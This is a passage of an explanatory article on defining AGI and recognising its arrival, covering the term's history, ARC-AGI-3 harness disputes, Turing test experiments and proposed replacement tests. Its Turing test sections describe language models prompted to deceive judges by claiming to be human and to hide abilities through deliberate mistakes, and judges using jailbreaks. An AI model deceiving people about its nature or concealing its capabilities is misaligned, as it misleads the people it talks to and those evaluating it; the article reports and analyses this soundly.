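# How artificial general intelligence is defined, and whether its arrival would be recognised

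## What is artificial general intelligence, and where did the term come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence system with broad competence at or above some human standard. People who use the term disagree about how broad the competence must be, which humans set the standard, and what test would show that a system meets it. The disagreement matters because AGI has become a milestone, meaning a named level of capability that people forecast, write into contracts or announce. Several of the largest AI companies say AGI is their goal, and Microsoft and OpenAI built a commercial agreement around it. A crossing is the moment or period in which a system first meets the criterion for a milestone.

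The word "general" distinguishes artificial general intelligence from narrow AI, which handles one kind of task. For example, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play draughts. A general system can take on many kinds of task, including some its makers did not anticipate.

### Generality and performance

The range of tasks a system can attempt (its generality) is distinct from how well it does them (its performance). *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator and the first large language models. The calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The early language models, which learned to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate, but they would attempt many kinds of task, such as translating a passage or writing code.

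A claim that AGI has arrived can rest on either generality or performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that the language models of the time already qualified, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Their argument was about generality, while a critic who replies that those models made elementary mistakes is talking about performance. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind restate the company's 2023 position that a system must be both highly capable and highly general, with human abilities as the reference point for each.

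Neither scale has an obvious stopping point. Ben Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term, conceded in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) that no real system will ever be totally general, so "general" has to mean general enough. He also told Musser that even the human level is "an arbitrary point".

A single performance score also hides how uneven a system's abilities are. Current systems have a jagged profile, meaning they are far above people at some tasks and below them at others. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’*, described the models of March 2026 as better than most people at mathematics and factual recall, but well behind the average person at learning from experience and keeping long-term memories. Burnell and colleagues propose measuring such profiles. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention and reasoning,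 and would give people and the system the same tasks, then record the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. In their view, a system that lags behind people in even one faculty has not matched the generality of human intelligence. An average over the ten would let excellent arithmetic make up for missing memory, so the choice between the average and the lowest score can decide whether a jagged system counts as AGI.

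### From a paper on arms races to a company goal

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the term in a 1997 conference paper on military stability, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He argued that self-replicating molecular factories, or production fully automated by advanced AI, could let states arm so fast that each would feel pressure to move first. He defined AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They had to be able to replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle, but they did not need to copy the brain or be conscious.

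Burnell and colleagues and Kahn both quote this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it seem to be mainly about matching a human mind. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reproduces the full wording in its overview, *AGI*. That wording is at least as much about replacing labour as about matching a mind. Gubrud also doubted that AI would ever sit neatly at the human level. He expected systems to develop in varied and unfamiliar forms, "bypassing human equivalence", which was a fairly good forecast of the jagged profile.

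Gubrud's paper had little influence, and the term was later invented again. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of chapters by researchers with ambitions towards human-level AI and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative, since narrow AI is real as well. He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him and who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the name, but it connected with the familiar word "AI" and with the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, and nobody had offered anything better. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Goertzel dates Legg's suggestion to 2002 "or so" and the book to 2005, while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give 2001 and 2007.

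The book's definition is quite unlike Gubrud's. Goertzel and Pennachin described systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems unknown when the systems were made. Their definition emphasises learning and doesn't refer to humans or jobs. Kahn fairly objects that it leaves open what degree is reasonable and which problems count. Legg's 2025 definition does refer to people. He defines an AGI as a machine capable of "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do", which he regards as the natural minimum. Kahn asks which things and which people this definition covers.

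This vagueness did little harm to the researchers who first took up the term, because they used it to bring together people with a shared goal, which didn't require agreeing on when that goal had been reached. There were few of them, and their subject was disreputable. Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked of building thinking machines in the 1990s was considered "a nutcase". In the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), he described organising a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, which was free to attend because he and his co-organiser Bruce Klein paid for it themselves. There he found that many AI researchers had kept their AGI projects private to protect their reputations. A full conference followed at the University of Memphis in 2008 and became annual, and Goertzel's colleague Pei Wang took charge of a journal. Goertzel kept the conferences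 open to every technical approach so that the name would stand for a goal rather than a method.

Companies did need a definition, or at least came to behave as though they had one. According to Kahn, Legg put the phrase on the front page of DeepMind's first business plan in 2010. Kahn dates OpenAI's use of it to the laboratory's founding principles of 2015, though the passage from that December's launch post quoted in AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* uses the term "human-level AI". By 2018 OpenAI had a charter that defined AGI by economically valuable work. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, the agreement covered the laboratory's models up to AGI but excluded AGI itself. Press reports at the time said OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when that point had come. The Information later reported that a 2023 contract contained a different criterion, the capacity to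 generate at least $100 billion in profits. The definition of a phrase first used as a stopgap book title now affected commercial rights. Other executives have been content to leave the term loosely defined. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition", as Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* reports.

### Neighbouring terms

Four other terms turn up in the same discussions, often as if they were synonyms.

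- Strong AI, in the sense that comes from the philosopher John Searle, is a claim about minds: a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same words for roughly what people now call AGI.
- Human-level machine intelligence, which surveys usually call high-level machine intelligence, is a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.
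- Transformative AI is any AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whatever its range of abilities.
- Superintelligence lies well beyond the human level; METR puts the line above every skilled human at intellectual tasks, and Kahn gives the stronger gloss of a system smarter than all humans combined.

Writers sometimes confuse AGI with related concepts. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, equates AGI with superintelligence in one sentence and with strong AI in the next. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence or are really asking whether the machine is conscious. Goertzel's circle expected AGI to lead to superintelligence but kept the two concepts separate. They differ because a system can be superhuman at one thing, as a calculator is at arithmetic, without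 being general.

The wording of a question can shift forecasts of AGI by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, which the survey framed as machines outperforming people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap reflects the time it takes to put a capability to use, and part is probably due to the wording, since the two descriptions are fairly similar. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters tend to treat as one: a capability exists somewhere, usually inside the company that built it; products and workflows come to include it; and effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable. In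 American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster, so the same lag may not apply to AI. Even so, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 could both be right.

### What it takes to reach a verdict

A usable milestone needs a concept, a test, a threshold on that test, and someone who decides whether the result counts. Turning a verbal definition into tests, a scoring rule and a threshold is called operationalisation, and it usually loses some of the definition's meaning. Forecasting sites, for example, have to write resolution criteria, the conditions under which they will settle a question or a bet. Sarma and colleagues point out that criteria concrete enough to check are narrower than what most people mean by AGI. Narrower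 criteria are easier to meet, so these sites' forecasts of AGI probably tend to be too early.

Thresholds for AGI usually depend on a human baseline, meaning the people a system is compared with and the conditions under which they are tested. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, given the same instructions and tools as the machine. Baselines in practice have been less rigorous. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) called ARC-AGI, relied on two people for the private tasks of the first version. They scored 97% and 98%, according to its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For the second version, between two and ten members of the public tried each task. The third version used about 500 people.

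That third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and the score compares the number of actions with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another, on the same set of games. The difference came from the harness, which is the software around a model, such as its memory, its tools and the way it carries reasoning forward. In the standard harness, Astra could take from one move to the next only the notes it chose to write. The other harness preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories instead of dropping them.

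OpenAI had raised the issue in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. They said the harness also cut off the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

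There is a reasonable case for each arrangement. ARC Prize wants the same minimal interface for every company's model, and thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. OpenAI wants test conditions that match the product people actually use. Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, but admit that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent on being handed a calculator. Comparing scores across different harnesses is indefensible. A comparison that circulated in September did this by setting Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that the site's own coverage had done the same. On the same harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump.

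The threshold is just as easy to change. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which roughly passes if the threshold is beating that average, though the score comes from a different set of games, but fails if the threshold is solving every game, as people can. ARC Prize originally used the second-best human as its baseline, but changed this after finding that one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score, as *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The baseline in the Astra results is the median player among those who completed the level, and with the richer harness Astra needed fewer actions than that player on 96% of levels.

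Whether this is relevant to AGI depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI meant learning unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do, Astra would have a strong claim to it. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and small games with fixed rules and a definite goal cover very little of that. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a tribute to the model for "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". In its own write-up, ARC Prize repeats a warning from the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and declines to claim that Astra is an AGI. OpenAI, which had the same model and scores to consider, said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent.

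## What does the Turing test measure, and has a machine passed it?

In the Turing test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. The test predates the term AGI by almost half a century, and for much of that time it was the best-known proposal for recognising human-level intelligence in a machine. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, it has no fixed set of tasks. The judge can bring up any subject, and the human baseline is a person taking part in the same game. Language models have now passed the version that researchers usually treat as standard. It is much less clear what this implies about their intelligence, partly because the test rewards resemblance to a person and partly because Turing never said what score would count as a pass.

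### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), by the mathematician Alan Turing, begins with the question of whether machines can think. The answer would depend on what people ordinarily mean by "machine" and "think", so the obvious way to settle it would be an opinion poll. Turing considered that absurd, so he replaced the question with one about a game.

In the original game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them written questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper he restated the game with a man in the woman's place, so that the interrogator is in effect choosing between a computer and a human. Most later writers use this simpler version, with one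 person, one machine, and a judge who knows that exactly one of the two is a machine.

Typed messages hide appearance and voice, which Turing thought irrelevant, and leave the judge free to ask about almost any human activity. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and an addition. The answer to the addition comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. Turing didn't remark on the error, but later in the paper he explained that a machine playing this game would hide its skill at arithmetic by making deliberate mistakes, because perfect accuracy would expose it.

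Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He expected language to change enough by the end of the century that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

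People later read the forecast about interrogators as a pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools at least 30% of judges in five-minute conversations, probably because the paper gives no other numbers for scoring the game. Turing didn't specify how long the game should last or how many rounds to play, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, and writers have filled the gap in incompatible ways. Some use the forecast's 70% figure as the limit on correct identifications, while others require the machine to do better than chance at passing for the human. A few compare how often interrogators are wrong when a machine plays with how often they are wrong in the game between a man and a woman.

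Turing's forecast is a poor pass mark because it describes what he expected of computers around the year 2000, and a judge who is right 70% of the time can still tell the difference between a machine and a person. Turing seems to have thought a real pass was much further off, since in 1952 he said it would take at least a hundred years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage and the time limit as adjustable settings that belong to his prediction, not to the test.

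### Objections to the test

Turing proposed that success in the game was sufficient for thinking. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block objected by imagining a machine that passes by looking up its answers. It converses as well as a person but has, in Block's words, "all of the intelligence of a toaster". A conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many ways, so programmers could in principle store a sensible reply to everything a judge might type at each point. The machine would find the conversation so far in its table and print the stored reply.

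Block's machine can't be built because its table would be too large. The computer scientist Drew McDermott calculated that 50 conversational exchanges would require about 10^22,278 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Anything that actually passes the test must therefore work in some other way, including language models, which are far too small to contain such a table.

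Block's argument still defeats the claim that passing logically guarantees intelligence, because a counterexample to that claim only has to be conceivable. The philosopher James Moor defended the weaker claim that passing a rigorous test is good evidence of intelligence, which later evidence could outweigh. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* explains that, on Moor's reading, someone who opened Block's machine and found the table could withdraw the verdict that it was intelligent. This seems the most sensible way to treat the test, although it makes a pass less decisive than its reputation suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that ruling out a giant table does not rule out every other way of imitating intelligence without having it.

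In 1980, John Searle argued that every computer program is an imitation of this kind. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book to turn incoming Chinese messages into sensible Chinese replies. The person does by hand what a computer does when it runs a program, yet understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding, however good the conversation is.

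The usual reply to Searle is that any understanding would belong to the whole system of person, rules and records, not to the person alone. This is more plausible if the system also has sensors and revises its own rules. Turing had already answered a similar objection from Geoffrey Jefferson, who held that a machine would equal a brain only when it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that anyone who demands proof of inner experience from a machine could equally demand it from other people, whom we politely assume to be thinking. This works well against someone who wants certainty but less well against Searle, because other people are built as we are, which gives us a reason besides conversation to credit them with minds.

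Searle's Chinese room argument has become more relevant to the Turing test now that language models pass short versions of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument threatens the test only if computers can simulate intelligent conversation, because otherwise none would pass undeservedly. People who accept the argument now have to give up the test as evidence of understanding.

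Robert French argued in 1990 that a machine could be intelligent and still fail the Turing test. People's answers depend on a vast number of associations they acquire by living a human life. A judge could test for these associations by asking whether "Flugblogs" is a good name for a breakfast cereal, or whether a pen makes a better weapon than a grand piano makes a wheelbarrow. French thought such questions would expose a machine without a human body and upbringing, however intelligent it was.

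Turing had conceded most of this. He allowed that machines might think in a way very unlike people and called the objection "a very strong one", but answered that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game anyway, since passing could be sufficient for thinking without being necessary. French's expectation that machines could not acquire human associations now looks mistaken, because language models learn a great many of them from human writing. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that questions about human experience were among the least effective ways to expose a machine. But their judges mostly made small talk, and a judge prepared with French's rating games might do better.

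### From Eugene Goostman to GPT-4

In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33% of the judges in a competition. News spread that a machine had passed the Turing test, a claim that relied on the 30% mark. Machines had been meeting that standard for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991, and that Cleverbot did even better in a 2011 demonstration. All of these trials were very small, and none gave much reason to think that an average interrogator would do as badly.

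Larger experiments came with language models. At first they mostly used a two-party version, in which the judge talks to a single partner and decides whether that partner is human. In a public online test described in *Identity from the Outside* (2026), judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games when it used the best of the prompts tried. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) then ran a controlled experiment with five-minute conversations, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Judges said "human" for 54% of conversations with GPT-4, 22% of those with ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and 67% of those with real people.

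The title of that paper is slightly overstated. If half the partners were GPT-4 and half were people, judges would be right between 56% and 57% of the time at those rates, which is poor but better than guessing.

The 67% also points to a weakness of the two-party design. Judges took a third of the real people for machines, so the result depends on how suspicious the judges are as well as on how well the machine talks. In 1952 Turing described a version with a jury and worried about this problem, since jurors might call everyone a machine to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. In the three-party game, a judge knows that one partner is human and the other is a machine, and can compare them directly. That should make the machine's task harder, and in earlier three-party trials judges had identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

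### The three-party experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran their three-party experiments at the University of California San Diego and published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. They recruited 126 of the university's undergraduates and, separately, 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify.

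The judge saw two chat windows side by side and had up to five minutes to question both partners, in messages of no more than 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that it would not answer implausibly fast. At the end, the judge decided which partner was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The two groups played 1,023 games in total, with a median length of eight messages.

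Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the older GPT-4o, and ELIZA. A basic prompt told every language model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. The prompt also supplied facts that the human participants would know, such as recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 also received instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

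The win rate is the percentage of games in which the judge chose the machine as the human. The table gives the results of these experiments and of a later one, which had a 15-minute limit and used only Prolific participants.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
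| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

When the models used the persona, judges in both groups picked GPT-4.5 as the human clearly more often than the real person. Prolific participants also picked LLaMa-3.1 more often than the real person, while undergraduates picked the two about equally often. The undergraduates were better judges overall, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about campus life or the latest slang, but they still picked GPT-4.5 over their fellow students more than two-thirds of the time.

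Judges mostly behaved as people do when they meet a stranger. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as most of Turing's sample questions do, in only 12%. To explain their verdicts, they most often cited the partner's writing style (27% of reasons) or the flow of the conversation (23%), and some said they could just tell.

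The most accurate judges typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message designed to make a model abandon its instructions. Few judges did this, and Jones and Bergen are unsure whether the tricks worked or whether better judges happened to use them. Judges also tended to be right when they picked someone as human for not knowing something. Those who fell for ELIZA often reasoned in a similar way, thinking it was too sarcastic or rude to be an AI, so by 2025 its crudeness helped it seem human.

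Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with a 15-minute limit and did not let judges finish early. The new experiment had 205 participants and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Even with the extra time, judges picked GPT-5 over the real person in 59% of games and LLaMa-3.1 in 56%, though they correctly identified ELIZA as the machine 83% of the time. GPT-5's margin was barely significant and smaller than GPT-4.5's had been, but since the model and the time limit both changed, it is unclear which change was responsible.

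A small Finnish experiment suggests that the result isn't peculiar to English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes 36 games in which the researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. Final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three, which met the researchers' preregistered criterion for a pass. With so few games, however, the result is also statistically compatible with judges who are right about twice as often as they are wrong.

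### What does a win rate above 50% mean?

Judges who cannot tell a machine from a person should pick each as the human about half the time. The judges in this test picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they did respond to a difference between it and the people it played against, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who knew this could identify the machine 73% of the time by reversing their verdicts.

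Jones and Bergen attribute the result to judges comparing each partner with their own idea of how humans and machines talk. A machine can fit that idea better than a real person does. They also argue that a win rate above 50% should not count as a failure, because if two humans played each other, one might regularly seem more human through personality or manner. This is a fair reply, and it means that GPT-4.5 resembled an unusually convincing person. GPT-4.5 had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old, and the human players might also have done better with that instruction. The test therefore measures how well a player fits judges' expectations, which can change quickly as people get used to chatbots.

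A machine passes by this standard if the experiment fails to show that it wins significantly less than 50% of the time, which is more likely when the experiment is small. With only the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 won 32 of its 76 games against Prolific participants (42%), which is not significantly below half for so few games. With the same prompt, it clearly failed among undergraduates. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to address this problem, because judges who reliably identify ELIZA as a machine can't all be guessing. GPT-4.5's results with the persona are too far above 50% to be explained by a shortage of data.

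The table also shows how lenient the 30% mark is. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 would both pass on the combined figures, even though judges chose the real person nearly twice as often. Among Prolific participants, ELIZA came within three percentage points of the mark.

Giving GPT-4.5 a persona raised its win rate from 36% to 73%. GPT-4o won 21% of its three-party games with the basic prompt, but in an earlier two-party study, where it had a persona, it passed for human in 77% of conversations. The two-party design is easier, which explains some of that gap but probably not all of it. So the claim that GPT-4.5 passed applies to GPT-4.5 with a particular set of instructions, much as an ARC-AGI-3 score applies to a model with a particular harness.

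Jones and Bergen do not think this undermines the pass. They argue that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into a model so that it no longer needed the prompt. They also point out that a persona cannot succeed through superficial tricks alone, because the machine has to seem more human than the actual person in the other window. These arguments support the conclusion that the models can imitate people, but they don't show that the models can work out how to do it themselves. The basic prompt told the models exactly what the goal was, and they still chose a manner that judges recognised as artificial. People had to find the persona that worked, so in a test of intelligence they arguably deserve the credit for it.

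### Has a machine passed?

At least three language models have passed a short version of the test, with ordinary judges and conversations of five or fifteen minutes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, whose latest example of a claimed pass is GPT-4, says that no reported test has followed Turing's specifications. But it also says that Turing left the length and the number of rounds open. Jones and Bergen's experiments have the main features he did describe, which are unrestricted conversation and a direct choice between a person and a machine.

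People who accept the pass disagree about what follows from it. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes those who infer that the models show signs of thinking from those who grant the pass and deny the intelligence. The experiments give the second group a good argument, because so few judges tested knowledge or reasoning. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness instead. In 1950 intelligence was the hard part of seeming human, and it no longer is. (This may be partly a case of the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.)

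The short version has a more basic limitation as a test for AGI, because five minutes of small talk barely tests most of the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues would measure. It can't show, for example, whether a system would remember on Friday what someone taught it on Monday. A longer test with more determined judges could cover much more.

### Longer and harder versions

The best-known attempt to set rules for such a test is Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass by 2029. Kurzweil (2002) set out the terms in *A wager on the Turing test*. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the proceeds go to a charity of the winner's choice. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member, appoints the judges and settles the details.

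In each trial, three judges interview four candidates by text: one computer and three humans, whom the rules call foils. Every interview lasts two hours, so a trial involves 24 hours of conversation. The computer then has to meet both of these conditions:

- At least two of the three judges declare it human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank equals or exceeds the median rank of at least two of the foils.

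If no judge gives tied ranks, a computer with a median rank of 3 or 4 always meets the ranking condition. It would fail only if two foils had higher medians, and only one candidate can have a median of 4, because that takes two of the three available 4s. A computer with a median of 2 meets the condition if at least two foils have medians of 2 or less, and fails otherwise. A computer with a median of 1 always fails. Even a computer that nobody could tell from the foils would fail fairly often by chance. A session includes at least three trials, and the published rules do not specify how many the computer must win.

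*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus based on Kurzweil's bet, which has a deadline of the end of 2029. In October 2025, the question's 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

Metaculus also has a question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), about a test designed to be harder to pass by luck or charm. The conversations are long, the judges understand AI systems and their weaknesses, and the human participants do their best to expose the machine. In October 2025, 175 forecasters gave a central estimate of May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. That implies only slightly better than an even chance by the end of 2029, compared with 85% for Kurzweil's bet. Different people made the two forecasts, but the gap suggests that forecasters expect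 informed judges to make the test harder to pass. Both forecasts predate the models of 2026, so they may now be too cautious.

The evidence on whether informed judges do better is mixed. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* reports that in the earlier online test, people who knew language models well or had more practice as judges were better at detecting them. Knowing about AI in general may be less useful than knowing a few specific tricks, such as the jailbreaks that worked for a handful of judges. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts, paying judges for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback, any of which could make the test considerably harder to pass.

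### Failing by being too capable or too honest

Even in a stricter test of this kind, a machine could fail because it is better than a person, and this problem gets worse as AI improves. If a judge asks for the product of two ten-digit numbers, or for a limerick that competently summarises Finnish tax law, a correct and immediate answer identifies the machine. To pass, it has to answer less well than it can, as Turing foresaw when he wrote about deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. A more capable system would have to hide more of its abilities, without a slip, during two hours with an expert judge.

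To pass, a machine also has to claim to be human. Jones told UC San Diego that for the models the test is "a game about lying". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines machines that refuse on moral grounds to lie, which a judge could catch by asking "Are you a machine?" Judges in Jones and Bergen's experiments asked something like this in 19% of games. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that without any prompt, a language model would fail trivially because it would admit to being an AI. Kurzweil's rules let every candidate invent a life history, but this doesn't help a system whose developers have trained it not to deceive people.

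Failing the Turing test is now very little evidence that a system falls short of AGI. A machine that failed in 1950 would almost certainly have lacked ability, but one that fails in 2026 may lack ability, have the wrong prompt, or be too accurate or too honest to seem human. A pass is still evidence that a system can imitate people, which matters a good deal to anyone worried about fraud or manipulation, but it is a poor guide to whether the system has broad human-level competence.

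### Proposals to replace the test

Philosophers proposed alternatives to the Turing test long before language models did well at it. Stevan Harnad proposed a test in which a robot must match people's senses and movements as well as their conversation. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues proposed the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by producing something that its designers cannot explain from its design and stored knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the result depends on how detailed the explanation must be, since nobody can explain every step of a large program but a vague explanation is always possible. Language models make this objection more pressing, because they would probably pass with almost any output if the explanation had to be detailed.

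Another approach still tests imitation, but across a wider range of tasks. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on three language tasks (captioning images, associating words and holding a conversation) and three vision tasks (estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting attention). They ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges, and found that the gap between people and AI is narrowing. Word association is close to what French had in mind, so judges can detect differences that they would miss in small talk. A system still does better by resembling a person, even in ways unrelated to intelligence.

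In "The next Turing tests", an article in *Science*, José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and colleagues propose abandoning imitation and evaluating AI from three standpoints instead. CHIA, a Cambridge research centre, summarises these in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026). "Diversity" concerns whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit its intended role. "Partnership" concerns whether working with it makes people more capable or leaves them dependent and less skilled. "Systemicity" covers its wider and longer-term effects on society. These are useful to know, arguably more so than whether a system can pass for a student, but they do not supply a threshold and could not settle whether AGI has arrived. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues would probably not see this as a flaw, because they reject the idea that AI progress follows a single scale on which human ability is one point.

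In January 2026, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, proposed a test specifically for AGI. In his "Turing-AGI test", the candidate is either an AI or a skilled professional, and has a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work for the candidate, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls and receiving feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled professional would.

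Ng's version keeps the best feature of Turing's game: a judge can choose the tasks, and the developers can't prepare for them in advance. It drops the requirement to pose as a human, so a system isn't penalised for being honest or unusually good at arithmetic. It also tests learning over days, which a short conversation cannot. Its weakness is that a system that excels at one job, such as call-centre work, might be very bad at another, such as accounting, so somebody would still have to decide which jobs, and how many, are enough to show general competence.

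## Can AGI be defined by human cognitive abilities?

The result of Ng's test depends on which jobs the judges choose. Several research groups have tried to avoid that choice by testing the mental abilities that people use in almost every job, such as reasoning and memory. Psychologists have measured these abilities for more than a century, so many tests already exist. It is harder to decide how to combine the results and whose scores should set the standard. A test designed for people also may not measure the same ability in a machine.

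### Levels of AGI

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a table that classifies AI systems by performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares the table to the standard levels of driving automation, which describe stages on the way to a fully self-driving car.

The rows of the table are levels of performance. Level 0 is software with no AI, and Level 1, "Emerging", roughly matches the performance of an unskilled person. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds for the others. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

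The word "skilled" makes these thresholds more demanding than they look. Most adults can't translate Finnish into Spanish, so a poor translation program would beat well over 90% of the general population. It would have to be much better to reach even the 50th percentile of people who can translate.

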